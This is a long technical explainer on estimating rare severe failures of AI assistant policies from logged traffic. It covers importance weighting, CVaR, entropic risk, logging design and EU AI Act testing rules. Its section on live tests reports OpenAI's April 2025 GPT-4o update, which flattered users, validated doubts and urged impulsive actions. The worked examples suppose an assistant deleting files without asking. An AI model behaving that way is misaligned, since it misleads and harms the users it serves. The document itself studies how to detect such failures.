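# Choosing AI assistant policies that avoid rare severe failures, using only logged traffic

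## Choosing an assistant's behaviour without testing it on users

Off-policy evaluation, a field of statistics and machine learning, uses records of one decision rule in operation to estimate how a different rule would perform. It is usually applied to medical treatment, online recommendation and other settings where trying out a new rule is slow, expensive or dangerous, which now include AI assistants.

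Operators of public AI assistants often consider changes such as a new system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every request), a stricter rule about when the assistant may use a tool, or a newer model. They hope the change will reduce severe failures, such as dangerous medical advice or the deletion of a customer's files. They do not know whether it will, and do not want to find out by exposing users to it. They do have a log of past requests, what the assistant did with each, and what happened afterwards.

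### The decision and its terms

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the problem in its standard form. A contextual bandit is a decision problem with one step per round. A context arrives, a rule picks an action, and only the outcome of that action is observed. For an assistant, the context is the user's request and any other information the system has at that moment.

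A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the assistant picks an action for a request. We write π(a | x) for the probability that policy π picks action a for request x. The logging policy, π₀, is the one that was running when the operator recorded the log. A candidate policy is one under consideration that did not produce the log. Much of the literature calls these the behaviour policy and the target policy. A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, with higher being worse. Most papers use rewards instead, where higher is better, so their formulas need a change of sign.

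An action can be a choice from a short menu or the entire text of a reply. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses a short menu. It compares rules for choosing which tool to use and which style to answer in at each turn of a conversation, using the deployment log of a health coach built on a language model. The study estimated the logging policy's probabilities afterwards by fitting classifiers to the log, and it treated each turn as a separate decision. It did not claim to give an unbiased estimate of what a policy would do over many turns.

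### Why the log's average describes the old policy

Suppose that when someone asks about a medicine, an assistant can either answer at once or ask a clarifying question first. The logging policy answers at once with probability 0.8 and asks first with probability 0.2. A bad outcome has loss 100 and every other outcome has loss 0. In a log of 1,000 requests, the assistant answered 800 at once, and 16 of those went badly. It asked a question first in the other 200, and one of those went badly. The average loss in the log is 1.7.

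The candidate policy reverses the proportions, answering at once with probability 0.2 and asking first with probability 0.8. The figure of 1.7 is a poor guide to it, because four fifths of the records behind that figure show an action that the candidate would seldom take. The remedy is to count each record more or less heavily according to how much more or less often the candidate would have acted that way. The importance weight does this:

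w(x, a) = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

| Action | Records | Bad outcomes | Importance weight | Weighted records | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 800 | 16 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 200 | 400 |
| Ask first | 200 | 1 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 800 | 400 |

The weighted losses total 800, an average of 0.8 over 1,000 requests. A direct calculation gives the same result. Immediate answers fail 2% of the time and questions 0.5% of the time, so the candidate's expected loss is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8.

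The method works because the logging probabilities cancel. If ℓ(x, a) is the average loss when the assistant takes action a on request x, then the expected weighted loss for that request under the logging policy is the sum over actions of π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × ℓ(x, a). Cancelling π₀(a | x) leaves the sum of π(a | x) × ℓ(x, a), which is the candidate's own expected loss. Huang and colleagues apply the same step to the whole distribution of outcomes by replacing the loss with an indicator that is 1 when the outcome falls at or below some level and 0 otherwise. The distribution matters for rare failures because it is impossible to tell from an average alone how bad the worst cases are.

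Many candidates always take the same action on a given request. For these, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) gives the weight as one divided by the logging probability when the logged action matches the candidate's, and zero otherwise. A candidate that always asks first would therefore put weight 5 on 200 of the records above and discard the other 800, giving an estimated loss of 0.5.

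The cancellation holds only if the logging probabilities are correct, an action leads to the same outcomes whichever policy chose it, and future requests resemble the logged ones. The logging policy must also have given nonzero probability to every action the candidate might take, a condition known as overlap. If the candidate sometimes refuses to answer and the old assistant never refused, the log contains no refusals to reweight.

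Even with overlap, the estimate can depend on very little data. One conversation contributes half of the 0.8 in the table, so the estimate would have been 0.4 if that conversation had gone well.

### Why a live test is a poor way to find rare failures

The usual way to choose between two versions of an assistant is an A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version. Measuring rare severe failures this way takes a lot of traffic. At a failure rate of one in a million, an operator needs three million interactions to expect three failures, and there is still a 5% chance of seeing none. To distinguish that rate from two in a million by two standard errors, the operator needs roughly 12 million interactions under each policy. Real users would experience about 36 severe failures during the test.

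A log has to be as large as the live test would have been, and usually larger, because reweighting makes some records count for very little. Its advantage is ethical, since the harm it records happened during ordinary service and studying it causes no more.

A live test can also miss a problem that is not rare. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April. The A/B test had tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side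 preferences and usage patterns, none of which measured sycophancy in enough detail. A log with only those signals would have missed the problem too, and reweighting it would not have helped, because a loss computed from those signals would leave out the harm.

### Legal limits on testing with people

Some live tests also need permission. *Article 60* of the EU AI Act governs tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions outside the Act's supervised regulatory sandboxes. The provider must get the national market surveillance authority to approve a testing plan, although no reply within 30 days counts as approval where national law allows that. The test may run for six months and be extended once for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and they must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. After a serious incident, the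 provider must report it and either mitigate the problem immediately or stop the test. The provider is also liable under ordinary liability laws for any damage.

Participants must give informed consent beforehand, except in some law-enforcement tests. Under *Article 61* of the EU AI Act, the provider must explain the test's purpose, expected duration and possible inconvenience, and how to request the reversal of a decision. People may refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason. The official reason for these rules, given in *Recital 141*, is "the possible consequences of such testing on individuals".

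These testing rules became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Digital Policy Alert database entry *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, extended Article 60 beyond the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as law enforcement and the administration of justice, to AI in certain regulated products. It also postponed the main obligations on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. As a result, the testing rules apply well before most of the requirements that a test would check.

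Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, and only before they go on the market or into service. A general chat assistant that is already live will mostly fall outside it, and an operator comparing two system prompts for such an assistant would not need approval under this article. Where the article does apply, it makes rare failures especially hard to study. Collecting three million interactions in six months would require more than 16,000 a day, all with people who have agreed to take part and who may differ from those who declined. The reversibility condition is a greater obstacle, because many of the outcomes an operator most wants to count are irreversible.

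### Three kinds of evidence

Reweighted logged outcomes are one source of evidence about a candidate policy. They are useful because they really happened, after a user read an answer or a tool ran, but they cover only what the old policy did.

Language models offer another source of evidence that older applications mostly lacked. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) observe in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that off-policy evaluation traditionally assumes that nobody can run the candidate. Running a language model costs little compared with grading what it writes. An operator can therefore use replay, in which the candidate writes fresh responses to the logged prompts without showing them to users. Replay reveals how the candidate behaves, including things the old assistant never did. It doesn't reveal how the user would react or what would happen later, so a person or another model has to judge how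 harmful each response would have been.

Such judgements can be badly wrong. Landesberg and Narayan compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, treating a stronger model's grades as the truth. When they built 95% confidence intervals directly from a cheaper model's scores, none of the intervals contained the true value in 50 repetitions. When they first corrected the scores using a small set of the stronger model's grades, about 95% of the intervals did. Their framework also includes a method that combines reweighted records with fresh responses.

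The remaining source is a limited live trial. It shows both the candidate's own actions and their real consequences, which neither of the other sources can do, but it puts people at risk. After its 2025 rollback, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches. A trial of that size can catch common problems but will seldom contain even one one-in-a-million failure.

### A running example

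An assistant has five configurations, A to E, each a fixed combination of system prompt and tool permissions that the operator has already approved for use. For every request, the system picks one of the five uniformly at random and records the choice. The log holds one million requests, about 200,000 for each configuration. Losses run from 0 to 100. A minor failure, such as an unhelpful answer that the user has to correct, has loss 1, and a severe failure has loss 100.

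The random choice is a kind of experiment on users, though it only uses configurations already thought fit for them, but it also means the operator knows that every logging probability is exactly 1/5. To evaluate the policy "always use A", the operator gives each record from A a weight of 5 and every other record a weight of 0.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures (loss 1) | 5% of requests | 2% of requests |
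| Severe failures (loss 100) | 0.02% of requests | 0.04% of requests |
| Expected minor failures in the log | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected severe failures in the log | 40 | 80 |
| Mean loss | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 |

B has the lower mean loss, so an operator who looked only at the mean would choose it. But B produces about 400 severe failures per million requests, compared with 200 for A. B does better only on minor failures, which are so much more common that they outweigh the difference in severe ones.

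At this sample size, the log gives stronger evidence of a difference in severe failures than of a difference in mean loss. The gap of 0.01 in mean loss has a standard error of about 0.0055, so it is just under two standard errors. The gap between 40 and 80 severe failures is more than three and a half standard errors. Whether the difference in severe failures should decide the choice depends on how the operator scores losses. The mean treats one severe failure as equal to a hundred minor ones, while measures such as conditional value-at-risk (the average loss among a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes) and entropic risk (which weights large losses exponentially) can give severe failures more weight.

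## Choosing how to score rare severe losses

A risk measure turns a distribution of losses into one number, so an operator can compare policies. The simplest is the mean, which favours configuration B in the running example. Most of the alternatives were developed for finance.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk at tail fraction u is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most u. Under A, the loss exceeds 0 on 5.02% of requests and exceeds 1 on 0.02%, so value-at-risk at u = 1% is 1. It is also 1 under B. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) call value-at-risk the industry standard in finance but object that it can miss very large losses beyond the threshold. Value-at-risk would still be 1 under both A and B if a severe failure had a loss of 100,000 instead of 100.

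Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss among the worst fraction u of outcomes. Some authors call it expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. The worst 1% of requests under A consists of all the severe failures (0.02%) and enough minor ones to fill the remaining 0.98%:

CVaR of A = (0.02% × 100 + 0.98% × 1) / 1% = 2.98

CVaR of B = (0.04% × 100 + 0.96% × 1) / 1% = 4.96

A now scores better than B, although B has the better mean. At the worst 10%, B scores better again, with 0.6 against A's 0.7. That tail includes every failure of either configuration and many requests with no loss. When u is at least the share of requests with any loss, CVaR equals the mean divided by u, so it ranks policies as the mean does. A and B switch order at u = 4.02%.

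Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that CVaR is also the result of a minimisation:

CVaR = min over c of { c + (1/u) × E[max(loss − c, 0)] }

Here c is a trial threshold. For A at u = 1%, the expression in braces is 7 when c = 0, 2.98 when c = 1 and 100 when c = 100. The minimum is at c = 1, which is the value-at-risk. With this formula, we don't have to find the tail before averaging over it. The expectation is an ordinary mean, which we can estimate from a log, and the expression is convex in c, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The same property later makes it possible to train a model on CVaR.

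Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that the loss distribution has no jumps, meaning that no single value has positive probability. Under that assumption, CVaR is the average of all losses at or above the value-at-risk. An assistant's losses do have jumps, because thousands of requests share the loss 1, and the shortcut then fails. The average of all A's losses of 1 or more is 1.39, and the average of those strictly above 1 is 100. Neither is the correct 2.98. Wan and colleagues prove that the minimisation formula agrees with another expression that handles jumps without difficulty:

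CVaR = ∫ from 0 to D of min{ P(loss > t) / u, 1 } dt

D is the largest possible loss. For A, the integrand is 1 for t between 0 and 1, and 0.02 for t between 1 and 100, so the integral is 1 + 0.02 × 99 = 2.98.

### Entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk

Entropic risk has no cut-off. It averages an exponential of the loss and then takes a logarithm to return to the original units:

entropic risk = (1/θ) × log E[exp(θ × loss)]

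Entropic risk approaches the mean as the positive parameter θ approaches zero, and the largest possible loss as θ grows without limit. For small θ, entropic risk is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. At θ = 0.05, the expected exponential is 1.0320 for A and 1.0600 for B, so the entropic risks are about 0.63 and 1.17, and A is again better.

Ranking policies by entropic risk is the same as ranking them by the mean of exp(θ × loss), because the logarithm preserves order. In effect, the operator is still using a mean, but with a new severity scale. At θ = 0.05, a severe failure raises the exponential by about 147 and a minor one by about 0.051, so one severe failure counts as much as 2,875 minor ones, compared with 100 under the ordinary mean. Policy A has 150 more minor failures than B for each severe failure it avoids, so A has the lower entropic risk when a severe failure counts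 as more than 150 minor ones, which happens when θ is above 0.0077.

Entropic value-at-risk combines this exponential with a tail fraction. It starts from Chernoff's bound, which limits how often a loss can reach a level t:

P(loss ≥ t) ≤ exp(−θt) × E[exp(θ × loss)]

Setting the right-hand side equal to u and solving for t gives a level that the loss reaches with probability at most u. Every positive θ gives such a level, and entropic value-at-risk is the lowest of them:

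entropic value-at-risk = inf over θ > 0 of (1/θ) × { log E[exp(θ × loss)] − log u }

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced this measure in 2012. It is never below CVaR at the same tail fraction. According to *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), it approaches the mean as u approaches 1 and the largest possible loss as u approaches 0.

| Measure | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.06 | B |
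| Value-at-risk, worst 1% | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2.98 | 4.96 | A |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.7 | 0.6 | B |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 | 0.63 | 1.17 | A |
| Entropic value-at-risk, worst 1% | 61.9 | 67.0 | A |
| Entropic value-at-risk, worst 10% | 34.6 | 37.9 | A |

Entropic value-at-risk is a very loose upper bound on CVaR here. At the worst 1%, it is about 21 times too high for A and 14 times too high for B. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that bounds of this type are more accurate for light-tailed distributions, whereas here the rare loss is a hundred times larger than the common one. The measure can still rank policies, but an operator should not report 61.9 as an estimate of the loss on the worst 1% of requests.

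### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of losses they are:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is never larger than another, whatever happens, its score is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the score.
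- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Subadditivity: the score of the sum of two losses is no higher than the sum of their scores.

Subadditivity matters to an operator who assigns different kinds of harm to different teams. Suppose dangerous medical advice occurs on 0.6% of requests and file deletion on another 0.6%, each with loss 100. Value-at-risk at 1% is 0 for each kind of harm, so both teams report no risk. Together the failures affect 1.2% of requests, so value-at-risk for the whole assistant is 100. CVaR at 1% is 60 for each kind and 100 for the total, which is below the sum of 120. CVaR and entropic value-at-risk both satisfy all four axioms.

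Entropic risk satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance. It is also convex, so the score of a weighted average of two losses is no higher than the same weighted average of their scores. It is not coherent, because it fails positive homogeneity. Föllmer and Weber point out that any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third, so entropic risk is not subadditive either.

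How much this matters is debatable. Föllmer and Weber consider positive homogeneity questionable even in finance, because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable no matter how much it is scaled up. For an assistant, the practical problem is that the choice of policy can depend on the units of loss. If the operator records losses from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 and leaves θ at 0.05, the entropic risks become about 0.00071 for A and 0.00061 for B, which favors B even though nothing about the assistant has changed. Keeping the original ranking after dividing the losses by 100 requires multiplying θ by 100, so a value of θ can be interpreted only alongside the loss scale.

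### What each measure assumes about the worst case

Each of these tail measures can also be defined as a mean loss under altered probabilities, and this second definition is called its dual. CVaR is the highest mean loss possible after changing the probabilities of outcomes, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/u times as likely as before. At u = 1%, the limit is 100 times. For A, the worst such change raises the probability of severe failures from 0.02% to 2% and assigns the other 98% to minor failures. The mean loss is then 2 + 0.98 = 2.98, which matches the CVaR found earlier.

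Entropic risk sets no limit on the increase but charges for it. If P is the original distribution and Q an altered one, then

entropic risk = sup over Q of { mean loss under Q − (1/θ) × KL(Q‖P) }

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(Q/P) when outcomes follow Q, and it grows as Q moves away from P. The worst Q multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(θ × loss) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For A at θ = 0.05, this raises the severe failure rate to about 2.9% and the mean loss to 2.93. Subtracting the penalty of 2.30 leaves 0.63.

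Entropic value-at-risk replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, KL(Q‖P) ≤ −log u, which is about 4.6 at the worst 1%. The worst Q within that limit makes severe failures under A about 3,000 times as likely, while the maximum under CVaR is 100 times. This explains the very high figures in the table.

These definitions help when an operator expects traffic to change. If the change makes no outcome more than 100 times as common, the mean loss afterwards cannot exceed today's CVaR at 1%. But none of the three measures can account for an outcome with probability zero, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) shows this numerically for entropic value-at-risk, which did not change when the loss from a zero-probability disaster was raised from 50 to 1,000. The paper's alternative measure rose by 807.5, because it allows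 probability to move to new outcomes, with a penalty proportional to the distance moved.

A kind of failure that has never occurred has probability zero in the log, so every tail score computed from logged outcomes alone leaves it out. Ganguly and Křetínský's alternative could include such a failure, but someone would first have to name it, assign it a loss and decide how far it lies from ordinary outcomes. The score would then depend heavily on those choices.

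### How errors in the loss distribution affect the score

An operator never knows the loss distribution exactly. Huang and colleagues call a measure Lipschitz if an error in the distribution can change the score only in proportion. Let F(t) be the probability that the loss is at most t. A measure ρ has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two distributions F and G,

|ρ(F) − ρ(G)| ≤ L × (largest difference between F(t) and G(t) over all t)

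Wan and colleagues prove the following constants for losses between 0 and D. The right-hand columns apply them to the running example, where D = 100.

| Measure | Constant | Setting | Value at D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | D | None | 100 |
| CVaR | D/u | u = 10% | 1,000 |
| CVaR | D/u | u = 1% | 10,000 |
| Entropic risk | (exp(θD) − 1)/θ | θ = 0.05 | about 2,950 |
| Entropic risk | (exp(θD) − 1)/θ | θ = 0.1 | about 220,000 |

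For CVaR at 1%, changing one request in 10,000 from no loss to a loss of 100 can add 0.0001 × 100 / 0.01 = 1 to the score, which is the change in probability multiplied by a constant of 10,000. The constant for entropic risk grows exponentially with θ, so doubling θ from 0.05 to 0.1 makes it about 75 times larger.

A larger constant does not always make a comparison harder, because the difference between the two policies may also be larger. A and B differ by 0.01 in mean loss and by 1.98 in CVaR at 1%. To guarantee the right order from the constants alone, the operator would need to estimate both distributions to within about 0.00005 for the mean and 0.0001 for CVaR. CVaR is therefore slightly easier to compare here, even though its constant is 100 times as large.

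Value-at-risk has no Lipschitz constant because an arbitrarily small change in the loss distribution can make it jump. At u = 0.03%, a policy with severe failures on 0.0299% of requests and minor ones on 5% has a value-at-risk of 1. If the severe rate rises to 0.0301%, value-at-risk jumps to 100. Another advantage of Lipschitz measures is that one error bound on the estimated distribution covers all of them at once, which Huang and colleagues use in their OPRA algorithm.

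### Yes/no harm labels

Many logs contain only a label for whether harm occurred. The loss is then 1 or 0, and the harm rate p determines the whole distribution. Neither CVaR nor entropic risk can fall when p rises, because CVaR becomes the smaller of p/u and 1, and entropic risk becomes (1/θ) × log(1 + p × (exp(θ) − 1)).

The same is true of every monotone measure that depends only on the loss distribution. Suppose two policies have harm rates of 1% and 2%. We can simulate both with the same random number between 0 and 1, counting harm under each policy when the number falls below its harm rate. Each policy keeps its own loss distribution, and the 1% policy never has the larger loss, so a monotone measure never gives it the higher score. The measure can produce a tie, as CVaR does when both rates exceed u, but it cannot reverse the order. With yes/no labels, a tail measure therefore adds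 nothing to the harm rate when ranking policies.

The decision then depends on which failures the labeller counts as harm. If all failures count, the harm rates are 5.02% for A and 2.04% for B, and no monotone measure can rank A above B. If only severe failures count, the rates are 0.02% for A and 0.04% for B, and no monotone measure can rank B above A. If the labeller grades severity instead, even on a three-level scale, the log preserves both the overall and the severe failure rates.

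Measures can still agree on which policy is better when losses are graded. Suppose one policy's exceedance probability (the probability that the loss is above a stated limit) is no higher than another's at every limit, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The argument with the shared random number then applies again, so no monotone measure that depends only on the loss distribution can prefer the other policy. Measures disagree about A and B because their exceedance probabilities cross. A is more likely to have a loss above 0, but B is more likely to have a loss above 1.

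### Per request, per user or per day

A tail score also depends on what counts as one outcome. In the figures so far, each request is a separate outcome and all traffic is pooled, so the score is the same whether a few people experience most of the failures or many people experience one each.

Suppose 1% of requests are in a language the assistant handles badly, and all of A's severe failures occur there. Then 2% of requests in that language fail severely. The CVaR at the worst 1% is 100 for those requests alone, while A's pooled CVaR is still 2.98. If B's severe failures are spread evenly, speakers of that language are far safer under B, although A has the better pooled score.

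Pooled CVaR gives groups some protection. Looking only at a group with a share g of traffic multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/g. By the reweighting definition, the mean loss of every group with a share of at least u is therefore no higher than the pooled CVaR. Here, the language group's mean loss is 2.05, below the pooled CVaR of 2.98. The guarantee covers a group's mean loss, not its tail, and does not apply to groups smaller than u, so an operator concerned about a particular group has to compute that group's score separately.

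Scoring per user shows how small risks accumulate. Under A, one request in 5,000 fails severely, so someone who makes 500 requests in a year has about a 9.5% chance of at least one severe failure, if failures are independent. Under B, the chance is about 18%.

Scoring per day reveals failures that happen together. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, so A averages two severe failures a day. If the failures are independent, the worst 1% of days average between six and seven. If instead a faulty tool causes 200 severe failures on one day in 100 and none on other days, the long-run rate and the pooled CVaR per request are the same, but the worst 1% of days have 200 severe failures each.

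Föllmer and Weber show that the entropic risk of a sum of independent losses is the sum of their entropic risks. If requests are independent, A's daily entropic risk at θ = 0.05 is 10,000 × 0.63, or about 6,300. With the faulty tool, it would be about 20,400. A daily figure well above the sum of the per-request figures is therefore evidence that failures cluster.

Larger units leave fewer records. At 10,000 requests a day, the one-million-request log covers 100 days, and the worst 1% of them is a single day.

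### Choosing a measure and its settings

The operator should start with the exceedance probabilities. If one policy's probabilities are no higher than the other policies' at every limit, the choice of measure will not change the decision. If the log has only yes/no labels, the operator can compare harm rates and should put any remaining effort into grading severity.

For graded losses, CVaR is usually the best default. It is coherent, it is in the same units as the loss, and "the average loss in the worst 1% of requests" is easy to explain. The tail fraction u needs to suit the failures of interest. Rockafellar and Uryasev give the worst 10%, 5% and 1% as common choices in finance, but in the running example both 10% and 5% favour B. At 5%, A scores 1.40 and B scores 1.20. At 0.01%, every request in the tail is a severe failure under either configuration, so both score 100 and CVaR cannot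 distinguish them. A reasonable u is somewhat larger than the highest severe failure rate among the candidates, but small enough that minor failures do not dominate the average. The operator should choose u before looking at the scores, to avoid picking a value that favours a preferred candidate.

Entropic risk suits an operator who wants every loss to count and can say how many minor failures equal a severe one. On the 0 to 100 scale, one severe failure equals about 171 minor ones at θ = 0.01, 2,875 at θ = 0.05 and 209,000 at θ = 0.1. Marthe and colleagues describe θ as hard to interpret and link it to more familiar quantities. An operator can set a loss limit and use the θ that minimizes Chernoff's bound on the probability of exceeding it, or set a tail fraction and use the θ that attains the minimum in the definition of entropic value-at-risk. For a tail fraction of 1%, the second method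 gives a θ of about 0.09 for both A and B, which makes one severe failure equal to tens of thousands of minor ones. Few operators would choose that ratio deliberately, so the ratio is worth calculating before adopting a θ found this way.

Marthe and colleagues also compute the best policy for every value of θ. In their multi-step planning problems, the best policy stays the same over intervals of θ and changes only at certain points. Doing the same for five configurations takes seconds. The choice between A and B changes only at θ = 0.0077. An operator who is sure that a severe failure is worse than 150 minor ones can choose A without settling on an exact θ.

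The operator must also decide how to combine the tail score with ordinary performance. A weighted objective adds them, for instance as mean loss + λ × CVaR. With CVaR at 1%, A scores better when λ is above about 0.005. A large enough reduction in minor failures can always offset an increase in severe ones under this objective. With a constraint, the operator instead sets a limit, such as a 1% CVaR of at most 4, and chooses the policy with the lowest mean loss that meets it. A constraint is better when the operator has a firm limit, but it does not reward improvements below that limit, and sometimes no candidate will qualify.

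With a short list of candidates, the two approaches can give different answers whatever the weight. Suppose another configuration has mean loss 0.066 and CVaR 3.9. The constraint selects it because B exceeds the limit and A has a higher mean loss. No value of λ selects it, because it scores worse than B when λ is below about 0.0057 and worse than A when λ is above about 0.0043.

The exact form of a constraint also matters. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train language models with a constraint on the whole distribution of harm scores, because a limit on the mean can miss rare catastrophic outputs. They compare the new model with a reference model at each quantile, add up the gaps where the new model is better, and require the total to reach a set minimum. In their tests, this made responses less harmful than a limit on the mean did. But the total leaves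 out quantiles where the new model is worse. With A as the reference, B's total is 0.0298 because it has fewer minor failures, and doubling the severe failures doesn't reduce that total. B would therefore pass any minimum up to 0.0298. An operator mainly concerned with severe failures can prevent this by limiting their probability directly. For example, allowing at most a 0.03% probability of a loss above 1 admits A and excludes B.

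## Recording the log and labelling harm

Reweighting uses two numbers from each logged record, the probability with which the system chose its action and the loss that followed. Both are easiest to record correctly while the assistant is running, because operators can seldom recover missing probabilities, or outcomes that nobody followed up on, later.

### What each record must hold

| Field | What to store |
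|---|---|
| Context | The request and everything else the system used to choose an action, with the user and the time |
| Available actions | Every action the system could have taken on this request |
| Action | The action the system chose, and the one it carried out if that was different |
| Probability | The chance of that action at the moment of choice |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, tools and sampling settings |
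| Outcome | The graded loss, with the date and the version of the grader |
| Outcome status | Observed, not observed or not yet known |
| Chance of review | The probability that a person would check this record |

The logged context has to include everything that influenced the choice of configuration. Suppose the system sends paying customers to configuration A more often, but the log doesn't record who was paying. A may then look safe only because those customers ask easier questions, and reweighting cannot correct for a factor missing from the log.

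The logged probability must be the one that applied to that particular request. In the running example, the system picks each of five configurations with probability 1/5. Suppose C needs a tool that sometimes goes offline, and the system then uses A instead. During an outage, A has probability 2/5 and C has probability 0. A record of A from the outage should have weight 2.5 under the policy "always use A", but its weight would be 5 if the log listed 1/5 for every request.

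The outcome status matters because a missing report doesn't show that a case was harmless. If users report only 30% of severe failures and the log treats every other case as harmless, A's 40 expected severe failures appear as 12. Some harms also take weeks to emerge, so the operator should wait equally long on every record before treating its outcome as final. An operator who keeps all these fields can later compute any weight totals a certificate requires.

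### Randomising among acceptable actions

If a system always takes the same action on a given request, that action has probability 1 and every alternative has probability 0, so reweighting the log cannot estimate how the alternatives would have performed. We can use the log to estimate a candidate's performance only on requests where the candidate takes the same action as the old system.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) derives the error that results when a candidate takes actions that never appear in the log. The weighted average omits the sum, over those actions, of the candidate's probability of taking the action times the action's average reward. More data does not reduce this error. Omitting rewards makes a candidate look worse than it is, which is cautious, but omitting losses makes it look safer. For example, a candidate might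 delete files without asking on 10% of requests and cause a loss of 100 in 1% of those cases. This adds 0.1 to its mean loss, which is more than A's mean loss of 0.07. An estimate from the log of an assistant that always asked first would leave out that 0.1.

The system should choose at random among actions the operator already considers acceptable. Where only one action is acceptable, such as giving an emergency number, the system should take it every time and record a probability of 1. The log can then be used to evaluate only candidate policies that also always take that action in those cases.

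For yes/no rewards, Douglas and colleagues derive the logging probabilities that minimize the mean squared error when estimating a candidate's mean reward. These probabilities depend on what the operator knows in advance.

| What the operator knows | Best probability for each action |
|---|---|
| Neither the candidate nor the reward rates | Equal for all actions |
| The candidate only | The candidate's own probability |
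| The candidate and the reward rates | Proportional to the candidate's probability × √(reward rate) |
| A range of likely candidates and the reward rates | Proportional to √(average squared candidate probability) × √(reward rate) |

The first two rows guard against the worst case, and the other two minimise the expected error. Following the second row means running the candidate on users, which the operator wanted to avoid. The first row supports the uniform choice in the running example. The last row also gives equal probabilities there if the five candidates are "always use A" to "always use E", all equally likely, and the operator has no reason to expect different failure rates.

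The square-root rule can increase harm during logging. Douglas and colleagues prove that the best logging policy for a known candidate earns at least as much reward as the candidate, which they present as a side benefit. If the yes/no outcome is harm, the same proof means that the best logging policy causes at least as much harm as the candidate. In the earlier example, answering a medical question at once fails 2% of the time, and asking a question first fails 0.5% of the time. If the candidate does each half the time, the rule would have the assistant answer at once on two thirds of requests. This would raise the harm rate from the candidate's 1.25% to 1.5% during logging, an increase of a fifth, while reducing variance by about a tenth. An operator studying severe failures should therefore not use this rule.

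The choice of logging policy can matter a great deal when there are many possible actions. Douglas and colleagues ran a simulation with 10,000 actions and evaluated a candidate policy that used only the ten best. A log of 1,000 records concentrated on ten promising actions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records spread evenly over all 10,000 actions. For practical use, the researchers suggest "soft-greedy" logging, which favours the actions that currently look best but still tries others. They advise only moderate greediness when the candidate is unknown. These results all concern mean reward, so they do not show which logging policy is best for estimating a tail.

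A small amount of randomisation is much better than none, but it yields few severe failures to study. If the assistant used its normal configuration 90% of the time and each of four alternatives 2.5% of the time, a million requests would include 25,000 for each alternative. Each of those records would have weight 40. An alternative with A's failure rate would produce about five severe failures, and one with B's rate about ten. The operator could detect an alternative ten times worse than A, but could not reliably tell A from B.

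### Recording the probabilities of generated text

When the system chooses among fixed configurations, the weight depends only on the probability of choosing the configuration. The wording of configuration A's replies varies between runs, but it has the same distribution under the policy "always use A", so the probability of the wording cancels.

Evaluating a new prompt or model from old replies requires the probability of each reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so small errors in them compound. Most measurements of these errors come from reinforcement learning, where one program, the inference engine, writes responses and another, the training engine, recomputes their probabilities. An operator faces the same problem when the software that scores a log differs from the software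 that served users.

Top-p sampling is a common source of error. It keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and p is 0.9, the system keeps the first three, and their probabilities become about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The fourth token's probability becomes zero, so a candidate policy that might use it lacks overlap with the logged policy.

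Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, describe two ways to deal with this. One is to record which tokens the system discarded and apply the same restriction to the candidate. The other is to turn truncation off, as they did in their experiments. Both have drawbacks for a public assistant. Restricting the candidate means evaluating a modified version of it, and turning truncation off exposes users to unlikely tokens that would otherwise have been discarded.

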